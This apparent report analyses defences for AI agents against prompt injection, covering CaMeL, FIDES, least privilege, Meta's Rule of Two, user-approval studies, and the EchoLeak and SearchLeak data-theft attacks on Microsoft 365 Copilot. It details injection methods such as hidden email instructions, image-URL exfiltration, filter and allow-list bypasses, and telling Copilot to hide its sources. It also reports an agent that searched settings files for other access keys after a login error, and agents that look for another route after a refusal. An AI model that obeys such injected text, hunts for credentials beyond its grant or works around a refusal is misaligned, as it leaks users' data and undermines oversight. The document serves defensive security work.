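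CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, checks the values as well as the steps. Willison describes its parts:

- The planning model reads only the user's request and writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python.
- The quarantined model has no tools. The program calls it to extract a value, such as an address, from untrusted text.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program.
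- Labels, which CaMeL's designers call capabilities, record where each value came from and who may read it. When the program computes one value from another, the interpreter carries the labels over.
- Policies are rules about what each tool may do with labelled values. The interpreter checks them before every tool call.

In the example, the notes are untrusted, so the address taken from them is untrusted too. If the policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops the email to the attacker and can hold it for the user's approval.

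The same thing happens when nobody has tampered with the notes. A label records where an address came from, not whether it is correct, so Bob's real address gets the same label as the attacker's. A policy can make an exception for addresses the user already knows, but a new address still needs the user's approval.

### FIDES: who may influence data, and who may read it

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label marks it as public or secret, or lists the people who may read it.

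When FIDES combines data, the result carries the restrictions of every source. Anything derived from an untrusted source is labelled untrusted. Anything derived from two documents can be read only by people who may read both. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read the other, only B and C may read a summary of the two.

CaMeL's planning model writes its program in advance, but the planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time. If the FIDES planner read an untrusted result, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides such results in variables. The planner can pass a variable to a tool unopened, have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents, or open it, which restricts what the planner can do afterwards.

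Before each tool call, ordinary code applies one or both of two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to make it or the arguments that the policy protects. The permitted-flow rule allows data to leave only if every recipient is already allowed to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a call that sends data out if it satisfies either rule.

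This handles the request better than a simple ban on untrusted recipients. If Bob is on the report's list of readers, the permitted-flow rule allows the report to go to his real address without anyone's approval, and blocks the attacker's address because the attacker isn't on the list. If Bob isn't on the list, FIDES has to stop and ask. If the user types Bob's address into the request, the trusted-action rule allows the email. CaMeL's labels also record readers, so a team could write a similar policy in CaMeL.

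### What the guarantee covers

Strict separation guarantees that untrusted text can't choose which tools run or in what order. Labels and policies also guarantee that a tool call is blocked if its labels break a rule, whatever the models output. This control is deterministic, so the attacker gains nothing by rewording the injection or trying again.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. If two versions of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, differ only in secrets that an outsider can't see, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also look the same to the outsider, where g is the combined effect of the steps the agent takes. This means those steps can't copy a secret into a public place.

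The proof doesn't rule out covert channels, in which an outsider learns something from the agent's choice of steps. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something secret. The proof also doesn't cover timing or the size of network messages.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The user's request is trustworthy. If the user pastes in an attacker's text, the planner treats it as a genuine instruction.
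- The planning model, the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy.
- Every label is correct, and every policy forbids what it should.

Even with separated models and data-flow rules, the answer may be wrong. An attacker can send an email instructing the quarantined model to write an empty or misleading summary, and data-flow rules won't catch this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three gaps to close before companies use CaMeL: the assumption that the first prompt is trusted, manipulated output, and side channels.

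Implementations can also have holes that the design doesn't. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two in CaMeL. First, the interpreter doesn't mark a variable as secret when secret data causes the program to skip the line that would change it. For example, a program might set a flag to "rich" and change it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the flag stays unmarked, and an email that depends on it can reveal that the balance is high. Second, CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that the labels don't cover. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

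An attacker would find the flag trick hard to use through the notes alone, because the planning model that writes the program never reads them. The trick is more dangerous if the user pastes in a malicious prompt. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a computer-checked proof that labels follow the data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks still succeeded against it in 2 of 1,296 runs.

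### An inbox with one malicious email

Suppose the user, Alex, asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The inbox holds a confidential sales forecast from Priya and an email from an attacker. In the dual-model design, the controller passes both emails to the quarantined model. The attacker's email contains an instruction to put the forecast at the end of an image address, and the quarantined model does so in its summary. The privileged model, which has received neither email, sends the controller a command to display the summary. Alex's browser then requests the image, which sends the forecast to the attacker.

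Separation worked as designed here. The quarantined model called no tools, and the privileged model followed only Alex's request. The theft succeeded because the quarantined model had both the attacker's instructions and the private data, and the display let its output leave the system. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly point out that when an email assistant's quarantined model drafts replies, a draft can carry hidden data to whoever receives it.

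FIDES leaves the same gap by default. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, although they note that a team can check replies too. A simple check on replies would still miss the attack. The summary draws on both emails, so only Alex may read it, and the reply goes to Alex. To catch the attack, the rule has to treat the image address in the reply as a separate recipient.

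A team can close the gap in any of three ways:

- Block outside images and links in the display. Willison included this rule in his 2023 proposal for any model that might mix untrusted text with private data.
- Treat every outside address in a reply as a public channel. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests this for links to sites that aren't on an allow-list. Only Alex may read the summary, so ordinary code refuses to load an image whose address contains part of it. A reply based only on public data can keep its images.
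- Give each email to a separate run of the quarantined model and have ordinary code join the summaries. The run that reads the attacker's email then has no forecast to leak. However, no model can compare the emails or combine them into one account of a project.

The display rule takes the least work, and a team that uses Microsoft's tools will probably need it anyway, because those tools apply their policies to tool calls. None of the three defences stops an attacker from asking Alex to copy a block of scrambled text and paste it into a website, an attack Willison also warned about.

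Reader labels can also prevent accidental leaks. In Microsoft's inbox example, which has no attacker, a colleague named Marco asks about sales figures he isn't yet allowed to see. An agent that has read both Priya's email and Marco's can't reply to Marco without approval, because only Alex is allowed to read both emails.

Separation therefore breaks the attack chain on its own in two cases. Either the model that reads the attacker's text has no private data at the time, or its output never reaches a tool that sends data or a display that contacts outside servers. An email assistant usually meets neither condition, so it also needs a display rule and a check on recipients.

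### How many tasks still get done

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the office tasks in AgentDojo. The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack. The averages weight the four groups equally.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
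| FIDES with policy checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |
| Share of tasks whose steps depend on retrieved data | 5% | 10% | 44% | 43% | 25% |

The headline result for FIDES is that it completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policy checks. Its completion rate is 34 points lower than the unprotected agent's. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the checked agent grew to 16 points. With the checks off, FIDES with o1 scored only 6.3 points below an ordinary agent, so a capable model can work well with hidden variables, and most of the remaining loss comes from the policies.

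With policy checks, FIDES stopped every attack. The unprotected agent carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES without policy checks carried out 21, because its planner could open untrusted variables and then act freely. A stricter planner that could never open them carried out none even without checks, so separation alone blocked the malicious tool calls in this test. That planner finished about 47% of ordinary tasks. The attacks didn't try to leak data through a displayed image.

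The labels in this test were better than a real team's would be, because the researchers put an "untrusted" label on every field that the benchmark's attacks use. No attack could therefore arrive through a field wrongly labelled as trusted.

Strict architecture doesn't appear to reduce an agent's usefulness more than a strict detector does. FIDES kept about 60% of the agent's usefulness. PIGuard, a detector, kept about half in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, and the adaptive attacker still usually beat it. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

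Later measurements of CaMeL are less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own competing system, SecureClaw, completed 59 and let a few attacks through. Adapting CaMeL to another test program may have lowered its score. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed, which again suggests that the policies are the main reason it completes fewer tasks.

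### Tasks that depend on outside text

People often want an agent to do what a document says, such as pay the bill in an attached file or work through a to-do list that arrived by email. These tasks are the hardest for any of these designs, because the user wants outside text to decide what happens next. Costa and colleagues found that most of FIDES's failures with GPT-4o were of this kind. For example, the policy stopped the planner from making a payment after it had read a file. The policy is designed to do this, because an attacker could have written the file.

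Many other defences share this problem with FIDES. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, concludes that most can't support tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds.

FIDES can let a small, fixed amount of information from untrusted text reach the planner. For example, to decide whether to create a calendar event, the planner uses the quarantined model to check whether an email requests a meeting. The software accepts only yes or no, which is too little information to carry an instruction. The quarantined model then extracts the date and guests into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. An attacker could still get a false meeting created, but could not get an email sent to a stranger.

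A team that allows such exceptions for secret data has to limit how many it allows, as it would limit page requests. Garby and colleagues also object that an auditor can't tell from a single run whether an answer was a harmless exception or part of a leak. Costa and colleagues didn't test these exceptions, so the figures above don't include any benefit from them.

### Tokens, delay and policy writing

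Running a second model and writing a plan use more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. For the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent.

At assumed prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, an unprotected task that uses 12,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens costs 1.6 cents. CaMeL would raise that to about 4.5 cents, which adds roughly $290 a day for 10,000 daily tasks. A team can reduce the added cost by using a smaller, cheaper model for the quarantined work, since extracting an address is easier than planning a task. Willison notes that this model could run on the user's computer, so that the company providing the planning model never sees the user's documents.

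There is less evidence on delay. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that unprotected agents took 11 to 14 seconds per task on AgentDojo, and that agents using its own defence took 32 to 41 seconds. It reports far longer times for designs based on heavy isolation, but the paper is promoting a rival method, so the comparison may favour its own. Waiting more than half a minute for an answer would annoy many users, though the delay matters less for an agent that works overnight.

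Writing the rules takes engineers' time, but nobody has published how many hours. According to Microsoft, connecting a new set of tools through its labelling software requires a developer to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from the inputs to the results, and write a policy or pick a ready-made one. An assistant with 30 tools therefore needs up to 90 descriptions, functions and policies, and somebody has to update them when a tool changes.

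Microsoft also suggests basing the rules on descriptions that tools may already have. A tool that only reads from a closed system can always run. One that reads from the open internet can run only with public inputs, and a destructive tool may always need a person's review. This saves work but depends on the descriptions being accurate.

A missing label can be worse than a strict one. Microsoft's FIDES software, released in 2026, treats any tool without a label as trusted and public. If a developer adds a web reader and forgets to label it, the text of an attacker's page can steer the agent as if the user had written that text. Microsoft acknowledges this in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) and asks developers whether the default should be stricter. For now, a team can refuse to start the agent when any tool lacks a label.

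### Cheaper versions in 2026

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that earlier tests overstated the drawbacks of these designs. The tests compared a protected agent that never asks for help with an unprotected agent that may do anything. But agents in use often ask the user before each risky step. GitHub Copilot Chat in VS Code, for example, needs approval to use any tool that isn't read-only. The researchers therefore counted the approvals each agent would need.

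They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies. It can avoid steps that the rules would block, and it has to justify opening an untrusted variable. These are the results on AgentDojo with o3-mini:

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every risky action | 24% | 48 |
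| The same agent with labels and policy checks | 36% | 32 |
| FIDES | 50% | 19 |
| Prudentia | 59% | About 17 |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals where FIDES needed 37, although it completed slightly fewer tasks, 73% against 76%.

This is a good argument for products that already interrupt their users. A team whose assistant now never asks for approval will still see the change as a loss, because its users compare the new version with an agent that finished 84% of tasks on its own. The count also assumes that people approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one.

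Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it lets the user vouch for a whole email. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. But FIDES then treats all of the email's text as trusted, so it no longer protects against a hidden instruction that the user missed.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia in a simulated web browser. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. But the only tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and the agent could do both without reading any untrusted text.

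Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are much harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL so that the planner writes a program for every screen it expects before it has seen any of them. The average program had 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo. The paper reports keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts at each task. The protected version solved 28% of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection when allowed only one attempt at each.

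In this test, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history again at every step. Step-by-step planning is therefore a poor choice for long tasks unless the team shortens the history. The increase in token use may be smaller in an email assistant, where tasks take far fewer steps.

The researchers left out data policies because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check, so an attacker could still mislead the model that reads the screen. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. The planner had already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the attacker didn't need to add an action.

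### Use in real products

Microsoft described FIDES as research in July 2025 and released the design in May 2026 as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. A developer can turn it on with a few lines of configuration, but the protection depends on the labels and policies for each tool. By default, the software hides untrusted results from the main model and has a second model read them. Microsoft says FIDES isn't worth using for agents that have no privileged tools or whose inputs and outputs all stay with a single trusted party.

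CaMeL appears to be further from everyday use. The security firm Sophos says in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that nobody has built a production-grade version.

Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on the connector that failed Willison's trifecta test. Developers can now have the connector label its results, and an experimental setting in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool uses those labels to enforce policies. An agent that has read both a stranger's public issue and private code can't post to a public page without review. Microsoft says the command-line tool doesn't yet cover all tools or other companies' connectors.

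The connector labels everything in a private repository as trusted, which keeps the agent useful for a company's own code. But if an employee pastes a customer's bug report into a private issue, any instructions hidden in the report would also count as trusted. The secrecy label would still stop the agent from posting private code publicly, but the integrity label would no longer stop the hidden instructions from triggering other actions.

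## Do less access and user approval stop the leak?

A team that can't rebuild its assistant around separated models can still give it access to less data or make it ask the user before it acts. Removing access passes the independence test for the data removed, even against undiscovered channels. Approval fails the test because it depends on the user noticing the bad request.

### Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials

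An assistant that summarises the morning's mail may need only 30 messages, but its credentials may open the whole mailbox. If ordinary code fetches only today's messages and the model has no search tool, an injection can leak only today's mail. But the assistant can then no longer look up what a supplier promised last spring.

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends giving agents as few privileges as possible, only when they need them, and removing them after each use. Short-lived credentials do little against a theft like the one at Superhuman, because such a theft finishes within a single task, while the credential is still valid. They help more when the attacker steals the credential itself.

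A narrow credential also protects little if a broader one is stored where the agent can find it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other access keys, with no attacker involved.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) measured how much narrow permissions help by running agents on seL4, a small operating-system core that refuses any call a program has no permission to make. The agents used GPT-4o mini and did the banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could use every tool, and 7% of the time when it could use only the tools its task needed.

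Alhindi also ran an assume-compromise evaluation, in which a script replaced the model and made every call the attacker wanted. The permissions still stopped 73% of the attacks. In both tests, every attack that got through used only tools the task needed. About half of those that fooled the model used the payment tool to send money to the attacker, which worked because permission to pay a bill didn't limit the recipient. An assistant that has to read and send email could leak email in the same way.

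With narrow permissions, the agent completed 58% of its tasks when there was no attack, down from 68%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real loss of that size. The permissions were also a best case, because Alhindi took them from the benchmark's solution to each task. A developer who doesn't know the task in advance would have to grant more.

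### Labels that keep files from the assistant

Many companies already label sensitive documents as confidential. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can use these labels in a data loss prevention policy, which Microsoft says can stop Copilot from processing labelled files and emails. The policy is meant to keep the data out of a task, unlike the labels in FIDES, which follow data through it. Employees then get no help from Copilot with those documents.

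The policy failed in early 2026. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a coding error let Copilot Chat use confidential emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was still rolling out the fix on 10 February. No attacker was involved, but an injection during those weeks might have reached emails that the company believed were protected.

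A team can check for this kind of failure by putting a labelled message about an invented project in every folder and asking the assistant about the project. Office365ITPros ran such a test after the fix. Copilot withheld the message's contents but said it had found a message, so even a working policy can reveal that a confidential project exists.

Labels also have gaps. Microsoft notes that a label on a meeting invitation covers the body but not the date, time or recipients. Microsoft planned to extend the policy to files in all storage locations, including local devices, from April 2026, according to its *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026). Unlabelled documents get no protection. For a site full of sensitive files, Office365ITPros recommends a separate setting that hides the whole site from Copilot.

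### Separate sessions for untrusted content

A team can also block the assistant's access to private data only while it reads untrusted text. For example, the assistant could browse unfamiliar websites in a session with no logins, and the user could start a new session for email.

This matters most for agents that work in the user's own browser, where the user may be logged in to a bank and a mailbox. Under the same-origin policy, browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading data on another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found that in the least restrictive ones, an attacker whose injection succeeded could use the agent to get around this policy. The researchers demonstrated this kind of data theft on ChatGPT Atlas and found the conditions for it in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet.

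Google's design for Chrome limits which sites the agent can use for each task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that a component with no exposure to web content decides which sites are relevant. Some of these sites are read-only for the agent, while it can also click and type on others. An agent buying ingredients for a recipe could use the recipe site and the grocery shop but not the user's webmail. Google first released a simpler version, which doesn't keep a separate list of read-only sites.

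Separate sessions don't suit an email assistant, because the inbox contains both the private data and the attacker's text. They also make it harder to compare a public web page with a private file. If the user copies text from the page into the private session, any hidden instructions may come with it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these choices into a rule for designers. Until software can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

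- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (for example, delete a file or make a payment) or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's main example is an email assistant that could satisfy the rule in three ways:

| Property removed | Meta's solution | What the user loses | What could still go wrong |
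|---|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant reads only emails from trusted senders | Summaries of everyone else's mail | An attacker takes over a trusted sender's account |
| B | The assistant has no sensitive data, for example in a test environment | Help with the real inbox | Little, as far as data theft is concerned |
| C | The assistant emails only trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Automatic replies to new contacts | The person approves a bad draft, or the display loads an outside image |

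Removing C leaves a typical user with the most functionality, but the team has to count every channel that can leak data as external communication, including image loading as well as the email tool.

An agent can also change its permissions partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The attacker's text may still be in its input, but the agent can't send anything out.

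Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice available while detection remains unreliable. He liked that, unlike his own trifecta, it covers harmful changes as well as data theft. He later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", since an agent with no private data can still do damage. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The combination is still safe against data theft, because the agent has no private data to leak.

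Alhindi found a more serious problem in systems with several agents. He built a system of five agents to pay a company's suppliers, and each agent satisfied the rule. But the agent that read email passed text to the others, which had private data and could take actions. A malicious note in an email reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and the agent changed a supplier's bank details in 7. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with an ordinary program that extracted only four fields from each invoice, and the note never reached any agent. The rule should therefore cover the whole system, including how agents pass text to each other.

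For agents that need all three properties, the rule depends heavily on human approval. Meta's example travel assistant satisfies it partly by asking the user to confirm each booking or payment. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm such requests blindly.

### What an approval request has to show

A user can recognise a theft only if the approval request shows where the data is going and exactly what the assistant will send. A question such as "Allow the assistant to open this page?" shows neither. OpenAI says its warning for unverified links shows the user the information that ChatGPT would transmit.

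Even those details may not be enough. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user would have to know how the agent made the file to spot the leak.

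The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four designs:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
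| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence or two | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better information more than halved unsafe approvals, although the difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. But each request took 33 seconds to review, so 20 requests a day would take 11 minutes. Volunteers who saw the best design still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though half of all the requests they saw were unsafe. In normal use, attacks are rare, so people have less reason to look closely.

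The approval request also has to describe the action accurately. Hossain and colleagues take the details from a record of the agent's actual tool calls, because a hijacked agent could describe a theft as routine work. Checkmarx has found ways to mislead users through the approval dialog itself.

### How often people approve

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming tool approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran a test in which 1,053 paid testers saw one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

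The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the results to argue for replacing these requests with an automatic check. Still, the decline during a session is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these.

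Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This cut approval requests from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, while people who decided on each action individually blocked 60%. Most of the group's rules told the assistant to ask, and when it did, they usually said yes. The study had no attacker and never put the participants' own data at risk.

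People also rarely notice deception by an assistant that an attacker controls. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested 303 people on realistic tasks with a compromised assistant, and 8.6% noticed the deception. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to check.

Some users avoid approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

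Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's test. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the text those tools return, so an injection in that text can't reach it directly. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. It is much more reliable than a tired user, but it can't guarantee that it will stop an attack.

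### Where approval works

Approval works best when checking the action is already part of the user's job. When an assistant drafts an email for the user to send, she can see the recipient and the text, and she has a reason to read both because the message goes out under her name. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they seem to read the plans.

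A team should therefore have its agent ask for approval only before actions such as emailing a new recipient or publishing something. Chrome's agent asks before it visits banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, makes a payment or sends a message. Parker adds that the model has no direct access to the saved passwords, so an injection can't make it reveal them even if the user approves every request.

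*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be undone. A user may be able to restore a deleted file, but nobody can retrieve data from an attacker's server, so a team should treat every transfer of private data as irreversible. According to the paper, agents also look for another route after a refusal, so refusing one request may not end an attack.

Before approving a draft, the user should see all its text, the full address of every link and the contents of any attachment, because an attacker could hide data in any of them. The program also has to display the draft without loading outside images, or the data could leave before the user decides, as it did in the Notion attack.

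## What happened when Microsoft 365 Copilot had several defences at once?

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, answers employees' questions by searching the emails, files and chats they can open. At the start of 2025 it had a classifier to catch injections, a filter that removed outside links from its answers, and a CSP that limited where images could come from. In June 2025, June 2026 and December 2026, researchers published attacks that got past these defences. Microsoft made repairs after each attack, so Copilot's history also shows how well the repairs held.

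### How the EchoLeak email reached the model

Ravia (2025), of Aim Labs at the security firm Aim Security, describes the first of these attacks in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. It exploited a flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker sent the victim one email, which the victim didn't have to open. The theft began only when the victim asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email to help answer it.

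Copilot would probably retrieve an email about one subject only for questions on that subject. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with many sections, each disguised as a guide to a topic such as staff onboarding or leave, and repeated their instructions in every section. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information it could find in the conversation and the retrieved documents, so the attacker didn't need to know what information the company had.

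### The classifier

Microsoft's classifier was meant to stop injections before they reached the model. The EchoLeak email got past it by addressing its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. The defence relied on injections looking different from ordinary mail, but ordinary business email is also full of instructions. The model followed the ones in the EchoLeak email although they were apparently meant for a person. Ravia adds that developers lack realistic examples for training such classifiers.

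A better classifier might have caught this email, but it could not guarantee catching the next version. To stop the theft at this point, Microsoft would have had to process outside email and internal files in separate model runs. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, recommend a hard separation of this kind, but their example only puts tags around outside text and tells the model not to obey anything between them. This still depends on the model following the instruction, and in the Silent Egress experiment tags alone stopped none of the 30 attacks.

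Reddy and Gujral also say Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. This is closer to real separation, but Copilot may then miss a customer's email that the employee needs.

### The link filter

Copilot had a filter that removed outside links from its answers before the user could click them, but it recognised only one of Markdown's two ways to write a link. It caught links in the usual form, where the address comes straight after the link's text. It missed those where the text has a label and the address appears next to that label on a separate line. It also missed images written the second way. Willison credits Microsoft for having a link filter at all, but notes the omission.

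The filter's designers assumed they had listed every notation that the display code would turn into a link. A filter that runs after parsing doesn't need such a list, because the parser has already converted both notations into the same kind of link.

This repair might not have been enough on its own, because the final version of the attack used an image address on a Microsoft site. A filter that removes only outside addresses might have left it in place. Removing every image the model wrote, as GitHub later did in its own Copilot Chat, would have stopped the zero-click theft.

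### The Content Security Policy

After the researchers bypassed the filter, Copilot's answer could contain an image from the attacker's server, but the CSP stopped the browser from loading it. The researchers then searched the list of permitted sites for one that would forward a request. Of the 29 different entries on the list, 11 allowed every subdomain of a site.

The researchers first found a SharePoint service that would contact an outside server, but only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Teams service that fetches web addresses for previews worked without an invitation. The attacker's email made Copilot write an image address on Teams that contained the attacker's address and the stolen text. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

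Superhuman's CSP had failed in a similar way, although the listed site in that case, Google Forms, stored the stolen data, while Teams forwarded it. In both cases the designers assumed that a request to a listed site would go no further. Microsoft could have stopped the zero-click theft by listing only servers that hold fixed files and moving services that fetch outside addresses to unlisted domains. But the researchers' first version of the attack used a link, which the CSP did not control, so a user could still have leaked the data with one click.

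Copilot also normally names the sources of its answers, which might have alerted the user to a strange email. The attacker wrote in the email that the recipient should never refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of its sources.

| Layer | Assumption that failed | Change that would have stopped the zero-click theft alone |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | An injection looks different from ordinary mail | No change to the classifier; keep outside email and internal files in separate model runs |
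| Link filter | All links and images use one notation | Remove every image the model writes, after parsing the answer |
| CSP | Listed sites don't pass requests on | List only servers that hold fixed files |
| Named sources | Copilot names every email it used | None, because the user sees the sources after the data has gone |

Aim Labs worked on the four layers one at a time until it got past each one, so together they gave less protection than their number might suggest. Once the researchers knew about the second link notation and the Teams service, the filter and the CSP no longer lowered their chances of success. Only the classifier and the model's own resistance could still have stopped them.

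### SearchLeak

Varonis, another security firm, published an attack called SearchLeak on 15 June 2026. Taler explains that the attacker put instructions in a link to Copilot's search page. The page took the search text from the link's address, and Copilot treated that text as a request. If the victim clicked the link, Copilot searched their mailbox and put the subject line of an email into an image address. Subject lines can be valuable because many services put login codes in them.

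The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so ordinary phishing filters would not have blocked it. The attack also avoided any control that treats only retrieved text as untrusted. A system with separated models would have passed the instructions to the privileged model, because they arrived as the user's own request. Microsoft could have removed this entry point by making the page show the text and wait for the user to submit it, though a careless user might still have submitted it.

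To guard against HTML in Copilot's answers, Microsoft's software put each completed answer inside a code block, so that the browser would show an image tag as text. But the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it. As soon as the tag arrived, the browser requested the image, and that request sent the data out before the code block was added. Cleaning each piece of the answer before displaying it would have stopped this theft.

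The image request still had to get past the CSP, which allowed requests to Bing. When someone searches Bing for a picture by its address, Bing's servers fetch the picture to analyse it. The researchers therefore put the attacker's address, with the email title in it, inside a Bing address. The CSP had no effect on Bing's servers, so they could then request the attacker's address.

Taler says that the theft needed all three flaws, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. The same was largely true of the filter and the CSP in EchoLeak. A vendor under pressure can therefore stop a published attack by fixing whichever flaw is easiest, but attackers can still use the remaining flaws in another attack.

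### Bing on the allow-list

The list of permitted image sites that Ravia published with EchoLeak in 2025 already included Bing's main domain and all its subdomains. EchoLeak had shown that a listed site is dangerous if it fetches addresses supplied by strangers, so anyone could have checked the other entries for sites that did the same. Bing was an obvious candidate because a search engine's main work is fetching web pages and pictures.

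According to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*, Microsoft patched SearchLeak in early June 2026. The patch left some route through Bing open, because by 20 August researchers had reported another theft from Copilot that went through Bing, this time without a click. The two attacks entered through different parts of Copilot, so the patch may have covered only the search page or only the code-block problem.

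Microsoft closed the later route on 15 November 2026, about 17 months after the list became public. Taler had also described the Bing function in detail on 15 June, so attackers had five months to look for another way to use it.

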